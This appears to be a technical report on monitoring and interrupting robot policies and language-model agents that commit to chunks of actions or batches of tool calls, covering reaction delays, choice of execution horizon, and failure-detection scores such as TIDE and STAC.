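# Monitoring and interrupting AI systems that commit to several actions at once

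## Action chunks and the delay they put into oversight

An action chunk is a short sequence of future actions that a control model predicts in one call. Most learned policies for robot arms now use chunks. The model receives a camera image and outputs perhaps a second of motion, and the robot carries out some of it before the model runs again. Some language-model agents can similarly issue several tool calls in one turn and get all the results back together. In both cases the system commits to later actions before anyone knows how the earlier ones turned out, so an overseer has fewer natural moments to step in.

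### The parts of a chunked system

A *policy* is the model that turns observations into actions. For a robot arm, an *observation* usually consists of camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's own joint readings. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the chunk that a policy predicts at control step t as

$$A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

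where H, the *prediction horizon*, is the number of actions in the chunk. Robots often run only part of it. The number of actions a robot carries out before the policy gets a new observation is the *execution horizon*, Q. (Many papers write s or K instead, and some call it the query interval.)

While those Q actions run, the robot is in *open-loop execution*, meaning new observations do not change the plan. The term describes only the policy. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that local feedback can continue underneath, so the motors may still correct their tracking of each command. The sequence of commands stays fixed. If somebody moves a cup halfway through, the arm keeps accurately following its commands towards where the cup used to be.

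A *stale action* is a queued action that the policy planned before such a change. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a system for serving robot models, attributes the problem to every action in a chunk depending on a single observation, so the later actions are the most likely to be out of date. (*vla.simd* (2026) uses "stale" more narrowly, for actions whose time slot has passed while the policy was still computing.) Even without an outside disturbance, small errors accumulate during open-loop execution. *When to Switch* (2026) found that they spike when a robot passes from one subskill to another, such as from approaching an object to grasping it.

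A *monitor* is a component that scores the policy's plan or its progress while the system runs. An *intervention* is whatever a person or program does in response. The two need separate names because an alarm alone prevents nothing. As Gao and colleagues stress, some component must have the authority to change the robot's commands and enough time to do it.

### Why designers use chunks

Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Their designers take a model trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data so that it outputs actions. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, by Kadam and Parsa's count, and they run a few times per second, while the robot needs commands tens of times per second.

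Action chunks give a robot a supply of actions to run while its model computes the next ones, so one call to the model serves many control steps. A robot running at 50 Hz needs a new command every 20 ms. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that the VLA π₀ takes 46 ms on a high-end consumer graphics card to process its inputs, before it starts to generate any action, and that a version of the larger OpenVLA model that its developers had optimised for speed took 321 ms. If a robot got only one action at a time from such a model, it would spend most of its time waiting.

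The other reason for using chunks is smoother motion. Human demonstrations often contain several good ways of doing the same thing, such as passing above or below an obstacle, and a policy that chooses afresh at every step may switch between them midway. Within a chunk, the policy follows one strategy, but it can still switch when a new chunk begins. Black and colleagues illustrate a case where the old chunk goes over an obstacle and the new one goes under it, so jumping from one to the other would require a very sharp acceleration.

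The way current policies generate chunks matters for oversight as well. To train a diffusion policy, designers add random noise to recorded action sequences and train a network to remove it. At run time the policy starts from pure noise and cleans it up over several passes until a usable chunk remains. A flow-matching policy also starts from noise, but its network outputs a velocity v, the direction in which to move the whole noisy chunk, and the policy takes n small steps along it:

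$$A^{\tau+1/n} = A^{\tau} + \frac{1}{n}\, v(A^{\tau}, o, \tau)$$

Here o is the observation and τ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished actions). *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that going from 0 to 1 typically takes ten steps, and that the usual schedule gives every action in the chunk the same number of steps, so no action is ready until all of them are. This delays the first action, but it also means that a monitor can read the entire chunk before the first action runs. Because each call starts from fresh noise, two calls with the same observation can produce different chunks.

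Two systems from 2023 made action chunking popular. Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT) learned fine two-handed skills on cheap hardware from 50 demonstrations, and Diffusion Policy beat earlier methods by an average of 46.9%. Kadam and Parsa describe chunking as standard in recent VLAs for manipulation, though most VLAs for navigation still predict one step at a time.

There is much less agreement on how much of a chunk to run. In *Rho* (2026), a recent flow-matching VLA, H is part of the training recipe and the operator chooses Q at deployment, which is common. The π₀ settings below come from Gao and colleagues, and the GR00T N1.5 settings come from *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The humanoid papers *ω-0* (2026) and *ζ₀* (2026) report settings for their own policies, and the last two rows come from the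 robustness benchmark *LIBERO-RIG* (2026).

| Policy and setting | H | Q | Share of the chunk that runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ on 50 Hz robots | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| π₀ on 20 Hz robots | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| ω-0 on a humanoid | 25 | 8 | 32% |
| ζ₀ on the HumanoidArena tasks | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| X-VLA on simulated tabletop tasks | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| openpi models on the same tasks | 50 or 10 | 5 | 10% or 50% |

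All of these fix Q in advance; Liang and colleagues propose letting it vary from chunk to chunk with the policy's uncertainty.

### A worked example: half a second between observations

Take a robot arm with H = 50, Q = 25 and a 50 Hz controller, whose policy needs 100 ms to compute a chunk and does so while the arm keeps moving. One control step lasts 20 ms, so a full chunk covers one second and inference takes five steps. The cycle goes like this:

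1. At time 0 the policy receives an observation and starts computing. The arm continues with the previous chunk.
2. At 0.1 s the new chunk arrives. The time slots of its first five actions have already gone by, and the arm filled them with actions from the previous chunk. Some methods fix those five in advance, so that the rest of the new chunk follows on from them; they are then the *committed prefix*.
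3. From 0.1 s to 0.6 s the arm runs actions 6 to 30 of the new chunk.
4. At 0.5 s the policy receives its next observation, and at 0.6 s the next chunk takes over. Actions 31 to 50 never run.

The policy gets an observation every 0.5 s. Each action is based on an observation that is between 100 and 580 ms old when the arm starts the action. Commands go out every 20 ms, which can easily make the feedback seem faster than it is.

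Now suppose something changes suddenly, and the timing of the change has nothing to do with the cycle. If it happens just before an observation, the first action that can reflect it comes 0.1 s later. If it happens just after one, the change has to wait 0.5 s for the next observation and then another 0.1 s for inference. Lu and colleagues put this into a formula. With inference time L and control step Δt, the reaction time is uniformly distributed:

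$$T \sim U(L,\; L + Q\,\Delta t) = U(0.1,\; 0.6)\ \text{seconds}$$

The mean delay is 0.35 s and the worst case is 0.6 s. The faster conveyor belt in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) moves at 5 cm/s, so an object on it would travel 1.75 cm during the mean delay and 3 cm in the worst case.

Running inference in parallel cuts the mean delay by only 0.05 s. If the arm stopped and waited for each chunk, the delay would range from 0.1 to 0.7 s, with a mean of 0.4 s. Most of the delay comes from Q. With Q at five actions, the smallest value that still keeps the arm supplied, the delay ranges from 0.1 to 0.2 s, but the policy then has to run without a break.

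The example's numbers are close to those of real hardware. Black and colleagues ran a two-armed robot with H = 50 and 20 ms steps, and their stop-and-wait baseline executed 25 actions at a time. They measured 76 to 97 ms of model latency, plus 10 to 20 ms for the network. The humanoid policy in *ζ₀* is slower, taking 212 ms per chunk, with 24 steps between queries. The same formula gives an average delay of 0.45 s and a maximum of 0.69 s for that policy.

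These figures are optimistic in some respects. The formula treats latency as constant and measures only up to the first action that *could* reflect the change. It does not account for whether the camera could see the event, whether the policy responds sensibly, or how long the arm takes to slow down. An event late in a task may never reach the policy, which is why *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark that alters the scene partway through, counts the cases that reach the change separately from those in which the policy is queried afterwards.

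A monitor that runs only when the policy does can also miss a change for up to 0.5 s. A monitor with its own sensor feed could, at best, notice the change immediately and trigger a new query, leaving only the 0.1 s inference delay. This would save 0.25 s on average and 0.5 s at most, minus the monitor's own processing time. Responding in less than 0.1 s requires an intervention that doesn't depend on a new chunk, such as braking.

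### Five tool calls in one turn

A language-model agent that calls tools usually reasons, issues one call, receives the result and then reasons again. *W&D* (Lin, Liew et al., 2026) contrasts this with parallel tool calling, where one reasoning step produces m calls, the environment runs them concurrently, and all m results come back together.

Suppose an office agent issues five calls at once: look up a customer, open the latest contract, update a price in a spreadsheet, delete an old draft and email the customer. If the lookup returns the wrong person, the agent finds out only after the *tool-call batch* has sent the email, whereas in the single-call loop it would have found out before changing anything. In robot terms, H and Q are both five, the observation is everything in the agent's context when it wrote the calls, and the last four calls are stale as soon as the first result comes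 back.

Making several calls per turn can save time and money. Lin and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. An agent making three calls per turn scored 68%, cost $65.70 for all 100 questions and took about 904 seconds per question. With single calls, it scored 66%, cost $102.50 and took 1,523 seconds per question. Raising the number of calls from three to five per turn further reduced the average number of turns, from 23.8 to 19.9, but accuracy dropped to 60%. With only 100 questions, that drop could be chance. Their agents mostly searched and read web pages, so a mistaken call did little harm beyond wasting money. The same batch size is riskier for an agent that deletes files or sends email.

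The two kinds of system can also be nested. In *ChunkAct* (2026), a language-model planner launches a robot chunk with a single function call and regains control only if a stage fails. A monitor that reads only the planner's tool calls would get no evidence while the arm is moving.

Software can usually wait between calls. A program can hold the second call for an hour while somebody reads the result of the first, and the main drawback is the delay. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multimodal Embodied Agents* that physical execution has to continue while the agent computes. This difference matters for nearly every method of intervention. Some robots do tolerate a pause. The arms in Black and colleagues' experiments can hold still between chunks because they track position commands. But Gao and colleagues give two cases in which stopping is itself a hazard: a legged robot that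 freezes mid-stride may fall over, and cutting the power to an arm may drop its load. Software actions can also be hard to undo, and a payment that has reached an outside service may be as difficult to reverse as a physical action.

### Where a check can sit and what can follow it

A chunk or batch offers four places for a check.

- Before the chunk runs, a monitor can read every planned action, or every tool call with its arguments, but it has no evidence yet of what any of them will do. If the robot must wait for the verdict, the check adds to the delay: 50 ms here would move the running example's range to between 0.15 and 0.65 s.
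- Between actions, a monitor can compare the plan with what is really happening. On the robot these gaps are 20 ms apart, so the check has to be very cheap or run alongside the motion. A batch of tool calls has such gaps only if the software runs the calls one after another.
- At the end of the chunk, the policy is about to use a new observation anyway, and a monitor can judge whether the last half second, or the last five calls, achieved what it should have.
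- After the task, a check can establish whether the result is right. It comes too late to prevent harm, though it can still prompt a correction or a second attempt.

If a check finds nothing wrong, the system carries on. Otherwise the possible responses are these.

- Truncation discards the actions that have not yet run, and the policy plans again from a new observation.
- Repair changes the remaining actions, or their speed, and keeps the rest of the plan.
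- A pause holds the system where it is until new information or permission arrives.
- A fallback replaces the plan with a prepared safe behaviour, such as braking or setting down a load.
- A rewind returns the system to an earlier state before it tries again.
- A handover gives control to a person, who needs time to take it.
- Refusal at an *approval gate*, a point where a person or program must allow an action before it runs, keeps that action from starting.

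## Choosing how much of a chunk to run before looking again

Designers usually choose Q, the amount of a chunk to run before looking again, by trial and error. A large Q gives the plan more time to go out of date. A small Q requires more model calls and more switches between plans that may disagree.

### The arithmetic of committing for longer

Suppose every control step has a 1% chance of making the plan outdated, say because an object slips or somebody moves it. The chance that this happens during a run of Q steps is

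$$P(Q) = 1 - 0.99^{Q}$$

which is about 10% for 10 steps and 40% for 50 steps. Looking more often does not make changes rarer, since five 10-step runs cover the same 50 steps and face the same 40% risk between them. It shortens the time the robot spends acting on an outdated plan. If we ignore inference time, a 10-step run contains 0.5 outdated actions on average and a 50-step run contains 10.9. That is 5% of all actions in the first case and 22% in the second.

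The model is crude. It assumes that every step is equally risky, although a grasp is more delicate than a movement through empty space. It also assumes that every change spoils the plan and that a new observation always repairs it. It leaves out the policy's own accumulating errors. Most importantly, it includes no penalty for looking again, so the best choice under the model is always Q = 1.

Experiments show that a small Q can worsen performance. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Tells When to Replan*, ran π0.5, the successor to π₀, on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. It succeeded 91.0% of the time with Q = 1, the worst result for any Q from 1 to 10, and 97.0% of the time with Q = 7. The larger Q also reduced model calls per episode from 176 to 23. On a real arm, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, saw the robot hesitate or stall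 when Q was 5 or less, because the first few actions of each chunk were tiny movements. On putting a Rubik's cube on a plate, it scored zero with Q = 5 and 81.5% with Q = 10.

Wang and colleagues combine the two costs in one formula. For a task of N actions,

$$\text{loss}(Q) = \left(\frac{N}{Q} - 1\right)c + N k \ln Q$$

where c is the loss at each join between chunks and k describes how quickly a chunk drifts away from what an expert would do. The first term falls as Q grows and the second rises, so the loss is smallest at Q = c/k. A policy whose chunks join badly should commit for longer, and one that drifts quickly should look more often. The logarithm is an assumption, and the formula serves only to show that a best Q can exist between the extremes.

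### Success rises and then falls

The same group varied Q for a version of π0.5 that predicts 50 actions at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent on LIBERO's four task suites.

| Suite | Best Q found | At best Q | Q = 10 | Q = 20 | Q = 30 | Q = 40 | Q = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 5 | 96.4 | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 81.2 | 71.5 |
| Object | 13 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 88.9 | 67.9 |
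| Goal | 15 | 93.9 | 92.7 | 90.9 | 86.0 | 78.4 | 74.5 |
| LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | 15 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 88.7 | 82.4 | 76.3 | 68.6 |

The average drops steeply, from 94.0% at Q = 10 to 70.6% when the robot runs whole chunks. The rise is easier to see in a version of π0.5 that predicts only 10 actions. Its success rate on LIBERO-10 climbed from 76.0% at Q = 2 to 90.4% at Q = 10, and running the entire chunk was best on three of the four suites. Liang and colleagues found a similar curve for GR00T N1.5 on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, with 47.0% at Q = 2, 61.2% at Q = 8 and 59.7% at Q = 16.

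Success does not always have a single peak as Q increases, however. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tried every Q from 1 to 50 on tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. When the task was to press a bell, success peaked near Q = 6, dropped by almost 40 points around Q = 25 and peaked again near Q = 35. The best Q also differed between tasks, from 8 for stacking two bowls to 37 for emptying a bin. Even within one task, simulated peg insertion, Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies*, found that Q = 6 worked best when the robot carried out its actions almost exactly, but Q = 2 did better once they added a lot of random noise to the actions. A designer who tunes Q under low noise may therefore choose a value that is too large for noisier conditions.

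### Rules that use the policy's uncertainty

Several research teams have proposed choosing a new Q for every chunk. Most of their rules assume that a chunk becomes less reliable after some point and that signs of this appear in the policy's outputs or internal calculations. The rules in this group need no retraining.

Adaptive Action Chunking, the method of Liang and colleagues, samples 20 chunks from the same observation and measures how much they disagree at each step. For the arm's movement it uses the entropy of a Gaussian distribution,

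$$E_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left[(2\pi e)^d \det \Sigma_i\right]$$

where Σᵢ is the covariance of the d movement components across the samples at step i. The method calculates this separately for translation and rotation and adds the entropy of the gripper's open-or-close decision. It then averages the total over the first h actions, giving Ē_h, and sets

$$Q = \max\left(\arg\max_h\,(\bar E_{h+1} - \bar E_h),\; \xi\right)$$

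The robot thus stops just before the average disagreement rises most sharply. The lower limit ξ is the shortest stretch of the chunk in which displacement, rotation and any gripper switch add up to more than a set amount. This limit keeps the robot from moving in tiny steps when entropy jumps early.

AutoHorizon, from Wang and colleagues, needs only one chunk. It uses the policy's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token (a piece of an image, a word or an action) contributes to the calculation for another. Let S_ij be the weight that action i gives to action j, averaged over the network's layers. The average position that action i attends to, with backward jumps removed, is

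$$\mu_i = \max\left(\sum_j j\,S_{ij},\; \mu_{i-1}\right)$$

The rule leaves out the actions with the most diffuse attention and finds the first remaining action at which μ grows by less than 0.3. Q is μ at that action, rounded down, plus one. A second pass does the same backwards from the end of the chunk. If the two stretches together cover the chunk, the robot runs all of it. Wang and colleagues interpret the plateau in μ as the limit of what the policy can predict.

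Xu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, use cross-attention instead, meaning the weight that each action gives to the camera images and the instruction. If p_ji is the share of action j's attention that goes to image or word token i, its dispersion is

$$E_j = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{ji}\ln p_{ji}$$

which can be at most ln N. The robot stops after the first five-step stretch in which the smoothed dispersion stays above 95% of that maximum and hardly changes. If there is no such stretch, it runs the whole chunk.

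The rule of Feng and colleagues applies only to policies that generate chunks by removing noise. Partway through, one can extrapolate the current velocity to the end and obtain an estimate of the finished chunk:

$$\hat A^{\tau} = A^{\tau} + (1-\tau)\,v(A^{\tau}, o, \tau)$$

For each action, the rule computes the variance of this estimate over the last five denoising steps. The robot runs the chunk up to the first action whose variance exceeds m + 2s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation over the most recent policy calls. The threshold has to move because the scale of the variance differs between tasks. On CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated robot attempts five subtasks in a row, the robot completed 4.04 subtasks with the moving threshold, 3.91 with a fixed Q, and at most 3.72 with a constant threshold.

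*Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that also chooses which chunk to run. It samples several chunks, slightly alters the starting noise of each and measures how much each action changes. It then keeps the chunks whose first actions change least and runs the one that remains stable longest. This cut policy calls by 25.4 to 60.3% relative to each model's default Q, with higher success rates.

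### Rules that use motion or past results

PACE, the method of Nie and colleagues, makes no use of uncertainty. People slow down as they reach a grasp, a contact or a release, and policies that learn from their demonstrations tend to predict the same slowdowns. The method calculates the speed of the planned motion,

$$v_j = f\,\lVert q_{j+1} - q_j \rVert$$

where q_j is the joint command at step j and f is the control frequency. After smoothing this curve, it gives each low point r the score

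$$C(r) = \min\left(m(r) - v_1,\; m(r) - v_r\right)$$

where m(r) is the highest speed up to that point. A low point therefore scores well only if the arm first speeds up clearly and then slows down clearly. The threshold comes from demonstrations of the task. The robot runs the chunk up to the first low point that passes, or to the end if none does.

These stops tend to fall near transitions between phases of a task. Annotators marked the transitions in 89 successful simulated trials without seeing where PACE had stopped. Of the 385 stops at low points, 307 (80%) were within 0.1 s of a marked transition, compared with 42 to 46% of randomly placed stops. Because all the trials succeeded, these results don't show how well the stops are timed when a task is going wrong.

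Zhao and colleagues instead learn Q from results. Their method, Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction (DEHP), leaves the policy unchanged and adds a small network, the horizon head. The head takes the current observation and the full chunk and outputs a probability for each Q from 1 to H. It learns through PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with task success as the only reward. The basic training signal after chunk k is

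$$\delta_k = R_k + \gamma^{Q_k}V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)$$

Here R_k is the reward during the chunk, V(s) is the estimated future reward from state s, and γ discounts later rewards. If the outcome is better than V predicted, training makes that choice of Q more likely in similar situations. The discount depends on the number of control steps, not the number of chunks. Zhao and colleagues prove that the head therefore optimises the task's ordinary discounted reward, so the formula doesn't inherently favour long or short chunks.

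### Gains over a well-chosen fixed Q

Papers often compare their rules with the default Q, which can be a poor choice. The next table instead uses the best fixed Q in each paper's tests, except for DEHP.

| Rule | Extra cost per policy call | Success with fixed Q → with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Action Chunking | 20 samples, about 23 ms | RoboCasa 61.2 → 62.0%; LIBERO 94.7 → 95.0% |
| AutoHorizon | about 7 ms | LIBERO 94.95 → 95.25%, with Q tuned for each suite |
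| Cross-attention dispersion | about 6 ms | ten RoboTwin tasks 61.6 → 62.9%; LIBERO 94.9 → 97.3% |
| Denoising variance | no additional samples | LIBERO 97.0 → 98.0% |
| PACE | 0.06 ms | 50 RoboTwin tasks 57.8 → 64.2%; LIBERO 94.5 → 95.3% |
| DEHP | one pass of a small network, after training in simulation | peg insertion: 23% average improvement over Q = 6 |

Most of these gains are around one percentage point. Feng and colleagues' headline improvement, from 94.75% to 98.0%, is relative to Q = 5. The gain over Q = 7, which they also tested, is only one point, or four episodes out of 400. In Xu and colleagues' RoboTwin test of π0.5, success fell steadily from Q = 10 to Q = 25. They tried nothing shorter than 10, so a fixed Q below 10 may do better.

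The two largest gains should also be interpreted with care. PACE's 57.8% comes from using Q = 25 for all 50 tasks, and the only other options were 5 and 50. On six tasks, Nie and colleagues also compared PACE with the best Q for each task. PACE was better on five, by 0.2 to 2.7 points, and 8.5 points worse on the sixth. For DEHP, Zhao and colleagues chose Q = 6 under low noise and kept it as the baseline at every noise level, even where Q = 2 was better, so some of the 23% could come from an unsuitable baseline. DEHP's project page also reports gains over the best fixed Q in furniture assembly and in joining a needle to a syringe. The DEHP experiments gave the policy state readings from the simulator, and the head's task would be harder with camera images.

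Independent tests of the two oldest rules disagree. When Nie and colleagues ran Adaptive Action Chunking and AutoHorizon on the 50 RoboTwin tasks, both reached about 59% success, slightly above the best fixed Q. Xu and colleagues got 57.0% and 57.6% on their ten tasks, well below the 61.6% for Q = 10. On Xu and colleagues' real robot, Adaptive Action Chunking chose such short runs that the arm kept pausing, and it succeeded in 18.3% of trials, against 51.7% for the best fixed Q. Their own rule reached 61.7%, six more successes in 60 trials than the best fixed Q.

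The stronger argument for these rules is that they can reduce tuning and model calls. On a real Franka arm, PACE succeeded in 88% of trials, compared with 87% for Q = 5, but needed 84.6% fewer policy calls per successful episode. Varying Q within a task also seems to help. When Nie and colleagues fixed Q at PACE's average for each of the six tasks, success rates were 1.6 to 10.6 percentage points lower than with PACE.

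### When committing to a chunk loses value

Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, study this question for Q-learning. In this type of reinforcement learning a network called a critic estimates the future reward of a choice, which here is a chunk of h actions. (The Q in the name stands for that estimate and has nothing to do with the execution horizon.)

The analysis compares recorded behaviour with a blind replay of the same actions. Suppose a cup slides left in half of the recordings and right in the other half, and the demonstrator follows it each time. The data contain two different chunks for the same starting state. A robot that picks one at the start and runs it without looking again will reach the wrong way half the time, even though every recording was a success.

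The condition they call *open-loop consistency* limits the mismatch between the recordings and the blind replay to some amount ε_h. Under the strong form of the condition, the learned chunking policy falls short of the best policy that looks at every step by at most the order of

$$\varepsilon_h \cdot \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma^h}$$

and they prove that a loss of this order can occur. If blind replay reproduces the recordings exactly, ε_h is zero and committing costs nothing. Longer chunks are not automatically worse. With γ = 0.99, the last factor is 10.5 for 10-action chunks and 2.5 for 50-action chunks, so the limit gets worse only if the mismatch grows more than about fourfold. The weak form of the condition keeps the critic's estimates accurate, but the policy can still lose a constant fraction of the maximum possible value.

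Li, Park and Levine also show that, under a separate condition called *bounded optimality variability*, a policy that plans whole chunks but runs only the first action of each stays close to the best possible, while one that runs the chunks in full can lose a great deal of reward. Planning far ahead can therefore be harmless as long as the robot looks often. Their algorithm applies a related idea by using a critic that scores long chunks to train a policy that outputs shorter ones. The theoretical results are all worst-case and concern learning from rewards. Policies such as π0.5 mostly imitate demonstrations, so the theory explains what makes commitment risky but doesn't give a value of Q for them.

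### Does uncertainty show when to look again?

The best direct evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who compared cross-attention dispersion with the policy's error on held-out demonstrations. The correlation was 0.19, or 0.21 after they allowed for later actions being harder to predict, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation. But the quarter of actions with the highest dispersion had an average error 10.4 times that of the rest. Very high dispersion is therefore a useful warning, but small differences are not very informative. Even this test counts any departure from the recorded action as an error, including movements that would have worked equally well.

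Disagreement between sampled chunks has a similar weakness. If half the samples pass over an obstacle and half pass under it, entropy is high although either plan would succeed. Wang and colleagues tested a simple rule that stops when four sampled chunks diverge. It reached at most 79.2% on LIBERO-10, compared with 91.9% for the best fixed Q. However, their version ran the average of the four chunks, which could steer the arm into the obstacle in the example above, so the test does not isolate the effect of the stopping rule.

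The meaning of the attention patterns is also unclear. Wang and colleagues report that all the actions in a π0.5 chunk attend to the same image and word tokens with nearly equal weights. Xu and colleagues, however, report that attention in π0.5 spreads out markedly for later actions, and their rule depends on this spread. They saw it most clearly in the middle and deep layers, while Wang and colleagues show averages, which may explain the difference.

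A policy can also be consistently wrong. Feng and colleagues prove that low denoising variance limits the numerical error from generating the chunk in a few large steps, but the finished chunk can still be the wrong thing to do. In one of their failures, the variance stayed low just before a grasp, the robot ran a long chunk, and the grasp failed. Overall, their rule succeeded in 21 episodes where Q = 5 failed and failed in 8 where Q = 5 succeeded. Looking again may not help either. In a failed trial of PACE, a robot that had to open a pencil case and put a pen in it got new observations after only 7 and then 6 actions, but the policy kept trying to insert the pen while the case was only partly open.

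PACE's results suggest that much of the benefit comes from recognising the phase of a task. PACE doesn't measure uncertainty, but it beat both Adaptive Action Chunking and AutoHorizon by about five points on the 50 RoboTwin tasks in a comparison run by its developers.

All of these rules set Q when the policy makes the chunk, so Q stays the same even if somebody moves the cup 0.1 s later. The rules may even slow the robot's response compared with a fixed Q, since they tend to set the largest Q while the arm moves through free space. In one simulated trial PACE chose 37 actions for an approach, which is 0.74 s at 50 Hz. With the 0.1 s inference time of the earlier example, the robot could take up to 0.84 s to respond to a change, compared with 0.6 s for a fixed Q of 25. The standard LIBERO and RoboTwin tasks do not move objects partway through a trial, so the success rates above hardly reflect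 this risk. LIBERO-MAX does change the scene, which makes it a more relevant test of Q. An operator who needs a guaranteed response time can put an upper limit on Q, but reacting sooner than that requires checking new observations while the chunk is running.

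## Scoring a chunk before it runs

The rules for choosing Q determine how much of a chunk the robot runs. Once the policy has predicted a chunk, a monitor can also score it to help decide whether the robot should run it at all. The scores in this section measure whether the policy is behaving as it does when a task goes well. They do not simulate the planned motion, so they cannot predict whether a particular chunk will knock over a cup.

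A monitor raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. Developers usually set this threshold using successful *rollouts* (complete runs of the policy on a task). Many of the tests below report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failed rollouts that the monitor flags and the share of successful rollouts that it doesn't flag. Flagging everything, or flagging at random, gives 0.5.

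### Agreement between overlapping chunks

A robot that runs only part of each chunk gets two predictions for the same moments. In the half-second example, with H = 50 and Q = 25, the last 25 actions of one chunk cover the same time slots as the first 25 of the next. The two predictions should roughly match if nothing unexpected has happened.

Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewind-IL*, measure the mismatch with a mean squared difference, the Temporal Inter-chunk Discrepancy Estimate (TIDE). For T overlapping steps and D action dimensions,

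$$\text{TIDE}_t = \frac{1}{DT}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\left(\hat A_{t-1,\tau,d} - \tilde A_{t,\tau,d}\right)^2$$

where Ã is the new chunk and  is the plan that the robot had before. Their main tests use ACT, which they query at every control step. ACT blends the overlapping predictions from earlier calls, and  is that blend.

For example, the old chunk might plan angles of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 radians for one joint over four overlapping steps. If the task is going normally, the new chunk might have 0.11, 0.20, 0.29 and 0.41. The squared differences are 0.0001, 0, 0.0001 and 0.0001, so TIDE is 0.000075. If a cup slips, the new chunk might pull the joint back, with angles of 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.00. The squared differences are then 0, 0.01, 0.0625 and 0.16, and TIDE is 0.058, about 775 times as high. On a robot with 14 action dimensions where only this joint's plan changed, the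 average would be 0.004, so a problem that affects one joint is harder to see.

Zheng and colleagues justify the score with a smoothness argument. If a small change ε in the observation can shift the plan by at most about Lε, then TIDE stays below about L²ε² in familiar situations. The argument holds only if there is essentially one way to continue. If a policy could pass an obstacle on either side, two calls may return different but equally good plans, and TIDE would be high even though nothing is wrong.

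The Sentinel monitor, which Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) describe in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, deals with this by comparing whole batches of chunks. Its consistency score is called STAC, and one version uses the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\hat D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\beta}$$

Here a and a′ are overlapping parts of chunks from the previous call, and b and b′ are the corresponding parts from the new call. The similarity k is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones. If half of each batch goes left and half goes right, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, even though the individual chunks differ. If every chunk in the old batch goes left and every chunk in the new one goes right, the score is 2.

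Committing to one side also raises the score. If the old batch is split evenly and the new one all goes left, the result is 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, although nothing is wrong. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) criticise STAC for this in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, and also object to Sentinel's summing of scores over the whole rollout. The running total detects persistent jitter, but it also grows because failed rollouts tend to last longer, so the alarm may come late.

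VLA-FAIL, by Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, returns to comparing single chunks but takes the size of the movement into account. A 2 cm mismatch matters more during a delicate insertion than during a fast sweep across the table. In this report's notation, the score is

$$\hat s_t = \frac{1}{D(H-Q)}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{v_d}\sum_{i=1}^{H-Q}\left|a^{\text{old}}_{Q+i,d} - a^{\text{new}}_{i,d}\right|$$

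where v_d is the range of the new chunk's movement along axis d during the overlap, with a lower limit so that a nearly stationary arm does not inflate the score. If the numbers in the TIDE example were positions along one axis, this score would be 0.025 in the normal case and 1.9 after the slip.

VLA-FAIL then smooths the score, giving 90% of the weight to the previous smoothed value and 10% to the new one. This prevents a single harmless change of plan from triggering an alarm, but it slows the response. If the raw score jumps to a new level and stays there, the smoothed score takes seven policy calls to cover at least half the change. At one call every half second, that is about 3.5 s.

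All three scores require chunks that overlap, so they can't be computed for GR00T N1.5 with H = Q = 16 or X-VLA with H = Q = 30, two of the settings in the earlier table. The actions in a committed prefix come from the old chunk, so they agree automatically and lower the average. A monitor should leave them out.

### How well TIDE detected failures

Zheng and colleagues tested TIDE on six tasks with a real two-armed robot. Their strongest baseline was FAIL-Detect (*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, 2025), which learns what successful rollouts look like and flags departures from them. The table gives balanced accuracy with ACT as the policy.

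| Task | TIDE | FAIL-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and box | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Pencil and notebook | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Box and wrench | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Drawers and hammer | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Toolbox and knife | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Folding a towel | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.78 |

TIDE flagged 92% of failures and FAIL-Detect flagged 91%, but TIDE had far fewer false alarms. It raised no alarm on 98% of successful rollouts, compared with 66% for FAIL-Detect. TIDE was weak on towel folding, where it found only half of the failures. Cloth moves differently each time, so successive chunks are inconsistent even when the folding goes well, which makes real failures harder to distinguish.

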